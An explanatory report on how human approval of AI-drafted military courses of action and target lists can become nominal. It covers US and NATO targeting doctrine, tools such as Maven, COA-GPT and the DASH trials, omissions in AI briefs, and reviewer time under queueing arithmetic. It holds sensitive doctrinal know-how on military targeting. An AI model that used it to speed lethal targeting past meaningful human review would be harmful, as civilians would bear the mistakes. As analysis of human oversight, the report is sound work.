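# Nominal Human Approval of AI-Generated Military Plans and Target Lists

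## Where human approval sits in military planning and targeting

Military headquarters have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, work that staff officers used to do themselves. The armed forces that do this generally say that a human still approves each plan and target. The value of that approval depends on where it falls in the process and how much other people or software have already decided.

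Human approval is part of two connected processes, staff planning and targeting. Staff planning turns a mission into an order, and targeting selects the people, places and objects that forces will attack in carrying out that order. In each process, the rules require consent from a designated person, called the approval authority, before a plan or strike goes ahead. Most public detail on both processes is American, though NATO's targeting doctrine follows nearly the same pattern.

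### Staff planning

The US Army teaches a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. Its field manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists the steps as receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production.

A higher headquarters sends down a mission, and the commander tells the staff how much time it has and which steps it may shorten. The staff then studies the higher headquarters' order, the enemy, the terrain and its own resources, and writes down the facts and assumptions the plan will rest on. At the end of this analysis, the commander issues a statement of intent and planning guidance, and the headquarters sets the criteria for judging the options. The staff drafts courses of action (COAs) only after these steps. Each COA is one complete option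 for carrying out the mission. The staff war-games each COA against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results and recommends a COA. The commander accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the staff writes up the chosen COA as an order.

The commander formally approves the plan at the sixth of seven steps, after the staff has decided which options exist. As a check, the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, has the commander analyze the mission separately while the staff does its own analysis, then compare the staff's work against the result. A commander who has done this can notice when an obvious option is missing. But a separate analysis takes time. According to the handbook, planning time is often extremely limited, in real operations as well as in training, and units respond by leaving steps out.

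The choice between options can also be a formality. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Lance Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the process, describes staffs that habitually produce one COA as directed, "with two throwaways" to make up the number, so that selecting a COA feels redundant to them. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, a notice announcing a newer Army handbook, Kuczynski (2023) reminds staffs that the process is more than a box-ticking exercise and does not work without the commander's involvement. Neither complaint involves AI, and commanders could sign a plan without really choosing it long before software could draft one.

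### Targeting

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American targeting manual for all the services, divides targeting into six phases. This section illustrates them with a hypothetical case in which analysts believe the enemy stores rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

In the first phase, the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, sets objectives and priorities and says which decisions subordinates may make. This happens before anyone has proposed the warehouse as a target.

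In the second phase, the warehouse becomes a target. Analysts find it and open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. The warehouse is now a target nomination, a proposal for attack that nobody has yet authorised. The first check, vetting, is optional. Intelligence agencies examine whether the target is what the analysts think it is. The commander asks for vetting where the risk of a mistake is high or where civilians may also use the site, but the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting everything because that would overload the agencies. The commander does not have to accept the agencies' conclusion. In the second check, validation, a board normally reviews the nomination against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own instructions on when it may use force). Under NATO's *Allied Joint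 Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, the commander chairs this board with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff, but may pass the chair to a staff branch.

If the warehouse passes, it goes on a list of valid targets, or on a second list if there is a restriction, such as a ban on a certain type of weapon. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. Being listed as a target does not mean the warehouse will be attacked. One of the force's components, usually the air, land or maritime command, has to nominate it again for a particular period.

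In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon would have the effect the commander wants, and trained staff estimate the harm to civilians and their property. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the decision passes from the commander to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Even below the threshold, the Joint Chiefs do not allow commanders to authorise a strike on the basis of a casualty estimate alone.

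The fourth phase is the commander's decision. Planners present a draft list of targets in order of priority, which the commander approves, approves with changes or rejects. In NATO, the approved list is a formal order to the component commands to engage the targets. In the fifth phase, units plan the mission in detail, confirm that the target's location and identity still match its folder, and strike. In the sixth, analysts assess the result and may recommend a second attack.

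Lawyers advise throughout, and some forces add a second adviser. In the British arrangement, as described in a 2026 War on the Rocks commentary, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. A lawful strike might still wreck a ceasefire negotiation, and the commander has no rule for deciding whether to accept that risk.

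Under the American manual, the commander in phase four signs a list of targets and normally hears a briefing that summarises the plan. Staff have by then condensed each target folder into a short brief, so the commander, who has the authority to refuse the warehouse, may never see the photographs of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make the whole list ineffective and force planners to find a different set. That advice is sound when targets depend on one another, as radars and missile batteries do, but it also puts the burden of justification on the commander who wants to remove one.

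### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The warehouse is a deliberate target because planners know of it in advance and have time to put it through every check. Preparing such a target can take weeks or months, so NATO asks its headquarters to begin the analysis in peacetime. Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear or change too late for that process, usually within the 24-hour period of current operations. The division is common among American allies, and the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) dropped the older labels "planned" and "immediate" to match it. The terms refer to timing, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones.

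The American sequence for dynamic targets is find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor picks up a possible target, and operators confirm its identity and exact position and keep watching it. Staff then check the law, the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. A unit strikes and reports back. The legal standards are the same as for deliberate targeting, but the target folder contains less information because the manual accepts that staff may know less about a dynamic target before they attack it.

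In deliberate targeting, the joint force commander or a delegate approves targets, but in dynamic targeting the authority often sits lower down, with whichever command post has the best view of the situation and direct contact with the crew. NATO calls this power target engagement authority. A commander who holds it may delegate it further if the operation plan allows, after considering the kind of target, the weapon and the likely harm to civilians. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs expect a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Outsiders cannot readily find out how abbreviated it is, because ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which holds the working procedures of the four American services, is restricted.

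### Where AI enters

Nearly all the software at issue here is decision support. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a human. In RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), three researchers at the British defence institute list the AI-enabled tools around the Maven Smart System, a data platform that the US military uses for targeting among other things. Set against the steps above, with the nomination and ranking of targets that the War on the Rocks commentator adds, the uses look like this:

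| Step | What the software can do | Whose consent comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Merge data from many sources; detect, classify and track objects and people | Nobody's, formally; an analyst opens a folder |
| Nominating and ranking | Propose targets and put them in order | The validation board, then the commander who approves the list |
| Matching weapons to targets | Pair aircraft and munitions with targets; estimate harm to civilians | The commander, or a higher authority for sensitive targets |
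| Drafting options | Generate, test and rank COAs | The commander who chooses a COA |
| Assessing | Estimate the damage after a strike | Whoever may order a second strike |

None of these tools fires weapons, but they can still determine what a force attacks in at least three ways. The most obvious is omission. An approver can only approve or refuse the options they are given, so a building that the software never flags will not come up for approval. The War on the Rocks commentator uses the term "triage trap" for workflows that limit in advance which options a commander sees.

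Ranking works less visibly. A draft target list often holds more targets than the force has aircraft for, so planners draw a cut line at the point where they expect resources to run out. Suppose a list has 300 entries and the line falls after the eightieth. A change in the scoring that lifts the warehouse from ninetieth place to seventieth moves it from the targets that will probably survive the day to those that probably will not, and the commander who approves the list need never learn that it moved. (The line is only an estimate, and urgent targets can displace others at any time.)

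The approver also relies on a description of the target, judging the warehouse by its label, its confidence score and the estimate of civilian harm. If software produced all three, the approver is checking the software's conclusion against evidence that the same software produced.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems place human approval at different points. Automated air defences, the commentator's closest comparison, complete an engagement without human intervention, within limits that a human set beforehand. The human approves a class of situations, and the machine later picks the particular target. With decision support, the machine picks the particular target first and the human then approves it. This gives the human much more control on paper, but it gives more in practice only if the human can tell a bad pick from a good one and is free to refuse it.

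According to the RUSI researchers, no algorithm takes in raw data and puts out a finished, approved target. They describe separate tools that do separate jobs, with differing degrees of automation and with people in between. This account fits the published doctrine better than the commentator's claim that AI now "reaches the verdict itself". But it leaves open how much those people change the tools' output, which is what matters for approval.

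### When approval is nominal

Approval is nominal when the rules require it and a person gives it, but the outcome would almost always have been the same without that person, because they lack the time, information, skill or freedom to refuse. Economists make a related distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision).

Suppose two colonels, in otherwise identical wars, each receive the same proposal to strike a warehouse at two in the morning. The first sees that the latest photograph is nine weeks old and asks for a new one, which shows men unloading crates of the right length. She asks who is in the bakery next door at that hour, learns that it is empty, and approves the strike as proposed. The second has forty proposals to clear before a meeting. He reads the title, sees that the estimate of civilian harm is below the threshold,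 and approves. In both wars, the same bomb hits the same building at the same minute, and the colonels' log entries are identical.

If the enemy had moved the rockets out a month ago and a clinic had moved in, the first colonel would see patients queuing at the door in her new photograph and refuse. The second colonel would still approve.

The question therefore has to cover the whole run of proposals an approver might receive, including the wrong ones, and makes little sense for a single strike. Even over the whole run, a careful approver with an excellent staff will seldom change anything, so the definition needs its second half. In the original story neither colonel changed anything, but her approval was real because she would have caught the clinic, while his was nominal because he could not have.

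Approvers can also influence proposals without refusing any. Staff who know that the first colonel checks the dates of photographs will start sending her recent ones, so the proposals will improve before they reach her. If she were removed, outcomes would get worse, though perhaps not for some months. A commander can have a great deal of influence through the guidance issued in the first phase and very little through the signature in the fourth. Each act of consent has to be examined separately, because a force asked about control at one step can point to real control at another.

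A high approval rate does not by itself show whether the approver reviewed the proposals carefully, because a competent staff produces mostly good proposals, which should be approved. If four of 200 proposals are wrong, an approver who catches all four approves 98 per cent, and one who approves everything unread approves 100 per cent. Refusals don't prove careful review either. An approver who rejected every fiftieth proposal unread would also approve 98 per cent, but would usually let all four wrong ones through.

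## How AI systems draft courses of action

Software can now write a first draft of a course of action (COA) in seconds. Staff otherwise do this work in the third of the Army's seven planning steps. In a typical design, staff enter the mission, a map, a list of forces and any constraints, and a large language model (software that produces text in reply to a written prompt) proposes options. A simulator or rule checker tests them, and the staff receive a shortlist, sometimes with a score for each plan.

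Published systems differ in the order of these parts and in how demanding the test is. These differences determine what the commander knows about a plan before approving it.

### Inside COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a planner they built at the US Army's research laboratory using GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. They include the prompt, so an outsider can follow a plan from input to output.

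In the test scenario, a task force has to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The model receives the mission as a single sentence and the terrain as a short paragraph that names four bridges and gives their coordinates. The list of forces gives the number, type and position of each of 16 friendly and 17 enemy units. In some runs, the model also receives a satellite picture with the units drawn on it. The prompt includes a few sentences of doctrine that name the standard forms of attack and defence.

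The model must give every friendly unit one of only two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The unit then follows that command until the battle ends or a new plan arrives. The model must also generate an explanation of why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, the tests that Army staffs apply to their own drafts. The claim that a plan is feasible therefore comes from the same model that wrote the plan, and nobody has tested that claim at this point.

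COA-GPT draws the plan on a map with a short summary, and a human reviewer can type changes. For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time. The first was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to the northern bridge and split the remaining ground units between two enemy artillery positions. Once the reviewer gives final approval, COA-GPT simulates the plan several times and reports the results. Army doctrine puts these steps in the opposite order, with the war game before the commander's decision. A commander who used COA-GPT as published would approve a plan based on its map and summary, before seeing any simulation results.

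The simulator was a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that died or retreated over a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. On average, the text-only version scored higher than earlier AI systems, and the best version scored within 3.4 per cent of a human expert who controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start while the others kept adjusting their orders.

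This is a limited result. The enemy's ground units held fixed positions at the crossings and its aviation flew a fixed patrol, so no plan was tested against an opponent that reacted to it. The score did not account for civilians, and it let the destruction of one enemy unit offset the loss of one friendly unit. *WARBENCH* (2026), a later test of language models on military decisions, objects that researchers still judge such systems mostly by tactical success and seldom by whether they respect legal and ethical limits.

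### Planners published since

Some newer generators don't use a language model. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes one that produces thousands of options for a battalion already in combat and estimates the outcome of each using field manuals based on historical experience. Generators that use language models have had mixed results. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a language model in a wargame and found its strategic reasoning still at an early stage, though developers have since released much stronger models.

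The most complete recent design is in *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhengzhou University in China. It divides the drafting among several AI agents. One agent searches for routes and keeps the best few. Another estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time. A planner then assigns bombers, fighters and launch times. A rule checker looks for violations, such as a plan that needs more ammunition than the force has, and returns a faulty plan to the planner with a list of what to fix.

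Plans that pass go into a two-dimensional simulator, where the enemy reacts. A second, specially trained language model predicts where the attacking aircraft will go, and the defences shift to meet them. After many runs, the system gives each plan a score:

Plan quality = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation

Cost combines lost aircraft and spent ammunition, and deviation measures how far the aircraft strayed from their planned routes. Someone has to choose the three weights (the λ values). A heavier weight on cost can rank a cautious plan above a more successful one, so the commander's ranking already reflects a judgement about how many aircraft the target is worth. Unlike COA-GPT, this design runs the simulation before the human decides.

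Against the reacting enemy, plans from the full system succeeded in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 49 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Huang and colleagues also tested the same plans against different enemies. Plans from one model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded 67 per cent of the time on the easier setting when another general-purpose language model controlled the enemy, and 4 per cent against the specially trained one. The averages for the weaker enemy are all whole numbers or thirds, which suggests they rest on only three runs, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a success rate means little to an approver who doesn't know how well the simulated enemy fought.

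A language model can also serve as the judge, but its verdicts may not be stable. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested AI referees in a scripted exercise about a computer security incident, where a die roll decided whether each action succeeded. Epstein had the same referee rule twice on the same rolls. When the referee could set the difficulty of an action freely, the second round of rulings changed 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes. When it could only adjust a number from a rulebook, 3 to 6 per cent changed. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the exercise contained no battle plans. Still, a headquarters that let a language model score its COAs would want to know whether a second scoring would favour the same plan.

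These studies tested the plans against simulated enemies, and no commander had to rely on them in a real operation. Armed forces may have better evidence that they do not publish. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), writing from within South Korea's defence establishment, propose a complete planning system in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* and note that secrecy and commercial interests limit public evaluations of such systems.

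### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' output with that of military staff. It has published some results, but no outside body has publicly confirmed them.

After DASH-2, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in about eight seconds. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he added that some of the AI plans would not fully work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the sensor that particular weather required. In the official account *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two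 vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, far more than a staff could read in that time.

The DASH-2 tools produced plans only in a narrow sense. They performed a function called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. Three hundred options for striking one target differ from each other much less than the same number of campaign plans would.

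Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance, which sounds better than the general's account. Both can be true, since staff also make mistakes, but neither Henley nor the general gives an error rate for the staff. Henley reports that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 per cent to more than 90, so a single flaw made more than a fifth of the recommendations invalid. If a tool with that flaw produced 6,000 solutions at the same error rate, more than 1,200 of them would be invalid for the same reason.

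In September 2025, DASH-3 came closer to full COA drafting. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. Among human participants, 48 per cent of options met that standard, and they typically took about 19 minutes. Henley compares the best of several tools with the humans as a group and gives no figure for the other tools.

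Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* explains who scored the plans for viability, by what criteria, or whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. This is a serious gap because, if the scorers only read the plans, they could have missed the kind of subtle error that appeared in DASH-2. Weather is one example, because the simulation did not fully include it and staff had to add its effects by hand.

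Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution about the human score. The Air Force had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. They had also read about 20 pages of briefing material, which some of them misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Staff working on familiar problems might score much higher than 48 per cent, and the tool might fall short of its 97 per cent if it had to use raw documents during a crisis.

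Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. That fits with a high viability score, since a workable plan can still need a good deal of improvement.

The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes a two-week experiment in July 2026 on tools that recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action, but gives no results. Executive Gov describes another experiment, MASH, in which seven teams were asked to support three functions: recognising something worth acting on, matching a weapon to it, and generating courses of action. Software that connects the three could carry an early mistake through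 to the final plan. If the first tool misidentifies a truck, the second will choose a suitable weapon for the wrong object and the third will build a sound plan around it.

### Agent Network and Thunderforge

The Pentagon wants to move this kind of software beyond experiments. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into decision options for commanders within seconds. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the official statement, in which the Pentagon promises rigorous testing, legal compliance and human authority over targeting decisions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

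These are stated aims, and Edwards reports no test results for them. A commander using COA-GPT enters a mission and asks for options, whereas Agent Network's agents are meant to scan continuously and can propose an option that nobody requested.

Thunderforge is a project to bring AI agents and simulation into higher-level planning at large regional headquarters, starting with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 with Scale AI as lead contractor.

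### Which faults show on the page

Some faults are visible in the plan itself. In the river-crossing scenario, a tank company could be left without orders, or the plan could use three aviation units when the force has two. Software finds such faults more reliably than people do, since it needs only the plan and a set of rules. Goecks and Waytowich give their model a template for laying out a plan, and in the printed template the order for an aviation unit carries the identification number of an infantry unit. A tired officer comparing ten-digit numbers might miss the mismatch, which a program would catch at once.

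Other faults are visible only to someone who knows more than the plan contains. To notice that DASH-2 tools had overlooked the right sensor for the weather, a reviewer would have to know the forecast and the sensor's limits, and think to compare them. Breaking Defense points out that such errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones.

Wrong assumptions are harder still to detect, because a plan built on one can be consistent throughout and score well in simulation. A plan for crossing the river may succeed in every run because the simulated enemy never leaves the bridges. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues show this effect in a small artificial test in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026). Plans from their simple generators, which used no language model, won 92 per cent of simulated battles when the enemy had one response. The same plans won 82 per cent when the enemy could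 pick the best of eight responses.

During development, Vidra and colleagues also discovered that their setting for changing how a scenario was framed had no effect. The program stored the user's change but produced the same plans. The researchers noticed because they compared plans across settings and found no difference. A staff officer using a system with a similar bug could enter new guidance from the commander and receive a polished plan that ignored it, with no sign of the problem in the text.

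The best evidence on hidden faults in current language models concerns mission analysis, the step before drafting courses of action. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on ten fictional crises. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, from which the models had to write a mission analysis brief. The best model met 62 per cent of the 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that experts had written for the briefs. Another language model graded the briefs, and it agreed with the majority view of four trained military planners on 78 per cent of the verdicts used to check it.

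Each brief contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, about two of them critical. A typical mistake was to present an unconfirmed report as fact. The report then looks like every other fact in the brief, and a reader can learn that it was unconfirmed only by checking the source document.

Omissions made up about 60 per cent of the failures on points that a brief should have contained, while incorrect or unsupported statements made up less than 2 per cent. The researchers sorted the failures by keyword and could not classify 28 per cent of them. In one case the packet named seven partner governments, but the model's brief referred to "willing regional partners", which was accurate but not specific enough for a staff to plan from. Models did best on facts stated in a single document, where they met 58 per cent of the requirements, and worst on judgements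 that they had to infer, where they met 33 per cent. They were especially poor at anticipating what the commander would need to know and decide later.

Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, during DASH-3. But a tool that makes no false statements can still omit information that would have changed the commander's decision.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human planners write briefs for comparison, partly because a planning team needs a week or more to write one, so they cannot show that a human staff would omit less. The 3,000-word limit on the briefs also accounts for some of the omissions, since scores rose when the researchers removed it, but a commander will usually want a short brief too.

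An AI system that drafts courses of action (COAs) may leave out an entire option. COA-GPT gives each unit one command for the whole battle, so it cannot propose that the tanks wait until the artillery is out of action and then cross. In the Zhengzhou system, the first agent discards all but a few routes, and the later agents plan using only those. In both cases, the commander sees several alternatives and may reasonably assume they are the full range.

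To find omissions in a plan, a reviewer needs an independent idea of what it should contain. Reading the plan more carefully is not enough, because every sentence in it may be correct. For MA-Bench, experts listed between 74 and 170 requirements for each scenario in advance. A commander in the field would have to identify the requirements through a separate analysis of the mission, if time allowed.

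## How much time is left for review when output grows and staffs shrink

Whether a staff has time to analyse a mission separately, or even to read each proposal properly, depends on how many reviewers are on duty, how many minutes they have and how many proposals arrive.

Review time per proposal ≤ (reviewers on duty × minutes available) ÷ proposals

Review time is calculated in person-minutes, so two officers who discuss a target for five minutes use ten person-minutes. The real average will be lower than the calculated limit because reviewers also eat, attend briefings and write up their decisions.

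### A thousand targets in a day

Suppose a force wants to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The review times below are hypothetical and do not describe that war.

A day has 1,440 minutes, so if 1,000 targets a day pass through a single approver's post, each can get at most 86 seconds of review on average. Having a deputy take the night shift doesn't raise this limit, because only one person is on duty at a time. If the commander instead approves the whole list in a one-hour meeting, the average drops to 3.6 seconds.

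Ten people reviewing without pause have 14.4 person-minutes for each target. The headquarters needs 20 people to keep ten on duty around the clock in 12-hour shifts.

The same formula gives the number of reviewers that a chosen standard requires. Say a proper review takes ten minutes, enough to open the target folder, check the date of the newest photograph, search the no-strike list and ask an analyst one question. A thousand such reviews a day take 10,000 person-minutes. Dividing by the 1,440 minutes in a day gives 6.9, so the headquarters needs seven reviewers on duty, each with about 11 free minutes in 24 hours.

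The time limit applies separately to each stage of review. If one lawyer must also review all 1,000 targets, that lawyer still has 86 seconds for each, even with seven intelligence reviewers on staff.

### Why delays grow so quickly

Seven reviewers would fall behind even with enough total time for the work, because proposals arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. When a dozen arrive at once, several have to wait, and the reviewers cannot recover the time they spent idle when none were arriving. A team with some slack can catch up between rushes, but a team with almost none still has a backlog when the next rush begins.

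Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how large the effect is. For a single reviewer, if proposals arrive at random and reviews vary in length in the way the standard model assumes, the average wait before a review begins is:

Average wait = average review time × (share of time busy ÷ share of time free)

A reviewer who is busy half the time keeps each proposal waiting for the length of one review. At 90 per cent busy the wait is nine reviews long, and at 99 per cent it is 99. The equivalent calculation for a team, with 1,000 targets a day and ten-minute reviews, gives these results:

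| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 7 | 99% | About 3 hours |
| 8 | 87% | About 6 minutes |
| 9 | 77% | About 2 minutes |
| 10 | 69% | Under 1 minute |

These are long-run averages. The three-hour wait would take weeks of steady work to build up, and the delay would be shorter on a single day that began with an empty queue. Six reviewers complete 864 reviews a day, so their backlog grows by 136 targets daily. If the average review takes 11 minutes instead of ten, seven reviewers complete only 916 a day, and their backlog grows too. Waits are longer still when proposals arrive in batches, such as when planners release a draft list.

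If the target is a missile launcher that may drive away, a three-hour wait has the same effect as a refusal. A headquarters can add reviewers, accept fewer proposals or shorten the reviews. In this example, adding an eighth reviewer cuts the wait from three hours to six minutes, so it is well worth doing if a qualified person is available. Accepting fewer proposals means giving up targets that the software has already found, and someone must defend that choice to a superior. Reviewers can shorten their reviews without anyone's permission. Unless the system records how long each folder was open, a 40-second approval looks the same in the log as a ten-minute one, so reviews can get shorter without anyone deciding that they should.

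*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that US Army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If each decision took ten minutes, that pace would require 167 reviewers. A single approver would have 3.6 seconds per decision. The actual load on each person would depend on how many units shared the decisions, which the stated goal does not specify.

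Witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### Targets vetted before the war

In a war that a force has planned for, most target reviews would build on earlier work, whereas the 1,000-target example assumes that every review starts from nothing on the day of the strike. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, along with its no-strike lists, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an investigation by *The Economist*. Hvylya adds that the command typically plans its orders to aircraft two days ahead, which also spreads the work.

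Suppose analysts vetted 900 of the 1,000 targets in peacetime. Each of those needs only a one-minute check that nothing has changed, while the other 100 still need the full ten minutes each. The total review time falls from 10,000 person-minutes to 1,900, which two reviewers could handle with a third of their time left. A large number of strikes in one day is therefore weak evidence of rushed approval without knowing how many of the targets were new.

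The value of the earlier work depends on what a reviewer can find in the one-minute check. The analysts may have examined the warehouse from the earlier example thoroughly two years ago, before the clinic moved in. A reviewer who only confirms that the folder is complete and has the right signatures will not discover the clinic, because that requires someone to look at a recent picture.

The stock of prepared targets also runs down as a war goes on, and analysts replace the targets already struck with ones they found that week. If half of the 1,000 daily targets are new by the second week, the reviews take 5,500 person-minutes a day and the headquarters needs four reviewers on duty instead of two, even though it is striking no more targets than before.

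### Twenty people and two thousand

So far the number of reviewers has been an assumption. In practice, one of the main attractions of the software is that a headquarters can do the same work with fewer people. The most often cited reduction is from 2,000 people to 20.

Probasco writes in her study that the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises and matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

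The two numbers count different things. The exercise cell had 20 people, whereas 2,000 people supported the 2003 cell, and Probasco does not say how many worked in that cell. The exercise cell also had outside support. At least 21 software and AI companies helped build the system, and developers, technicians and testers attended the exercises. A fair comparison would count either both cells or both supporting organisations.

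Probasco also does not define "performance" in this passage or cite a source for the claim. It could refer to the number of targets per hour, the time from detection to strike, or something else. Two cells could match on any of these measures while one made many more mistakes. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, so there was no chance that a real clinic had opened beside a target. The corps also worked with the developers in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so the software was fitted to the task on which its users reported success.

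The study set out to explain how soldiers and companies managed to build the system, so none of this is a criticism of it as a whole. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The interviewees knew the system well, but many had a stake in its success.

CSIS later quoted the passage as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but added no new evidence. According to Hvylya, Joe O'Callaghan, the now retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said on a podcast that Maven had cut the staff needed to plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War by 90 per cent. The earlier claim, about handling urgent targets, implies a cut of 99 per cent. Both can be true because the jobs are different, but a headquarters that cut its staff by 99 per cent when its work allowed only 90 would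 have a tenth of the people it needed.

Maven plausibly saves a great deal of labour. It replaces manual searches, phone calls and retyping, and soldiers who used it in exercises believed that it made them much faster. The comparison does not include how many of the 2,000 people were checking targets, so it cannot be used to work out how much review disappeared with them.

### Which cuts officials have tied to AI

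American headquarters did lose many people in 2025 and 2026, but officials have tied only some of the losses to AI.

The link between automation and staff cuts is clearest in the civilian workforce. In the Department of Defense's *Initiating the Workforce Acceleration and Recapitalization Initiative* (2025), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that an honest analysis would reveal chances to automate routine tasks, "particularly at the headquarters level". The net effect, he wrote, would be fewer civilian posts. He also gave duplicated functions and excessive bureaucracy as reasons for the cuts. The department's guidance for the review that followed, *Workforce Acceleration Recapitalization Initiative Organizational Review*, lists the use of automation and AI among its principles, along with fiscal discipline and the removal of outdated roles.

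The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about a tenth of the total, according to *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026). That figure covers the whole department and does not show how many of the positions involved planning or targeting, or how many were cut because software could do the work. The Pentagon may not know, since congressional auditors found that it did not plan to assess how the cuts affected productivity (Defense One, 2026). The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, was among at least three bodies that had not given Congress a required explanation of why and how they would make their cuts. The auditors' report, GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026), recommends that the department assess the lessons of the reductions.

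Other cuts had different official reasons. The U.S. Army's *Letter to the Force* announced that the service would eliminate 1,000 staff positions at Army headquarters to fill combat units. It separately promised AI in command posts to speed up decisions. A Department of Defense (2025) order on reforming the Army calls for AI-driven command and control at theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. The Army is therefore shrinking its top headquarters and automating its field headquarters in the same few years, but it has not said publicly that one makes the other possible.

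The Army is also reducing some of its specialist officer fields, including strategy and simulation. Military Times' *Army officer communities face cuts in service-wide restructuring* (2026) quotes Brigadier General Gregory Johnson, who oversees personnel management, as saying that the affected fields contain "a couple thousand" soldiers in all. The Army would not say how many posts would go, though unnamed sources said some fields might shrink by half. Johnson described a general realignment towards technology, in which officers would have three years to move. Operations research will grow, and he sees AI skills emerging there, but he did not say that software would replace the strategists.

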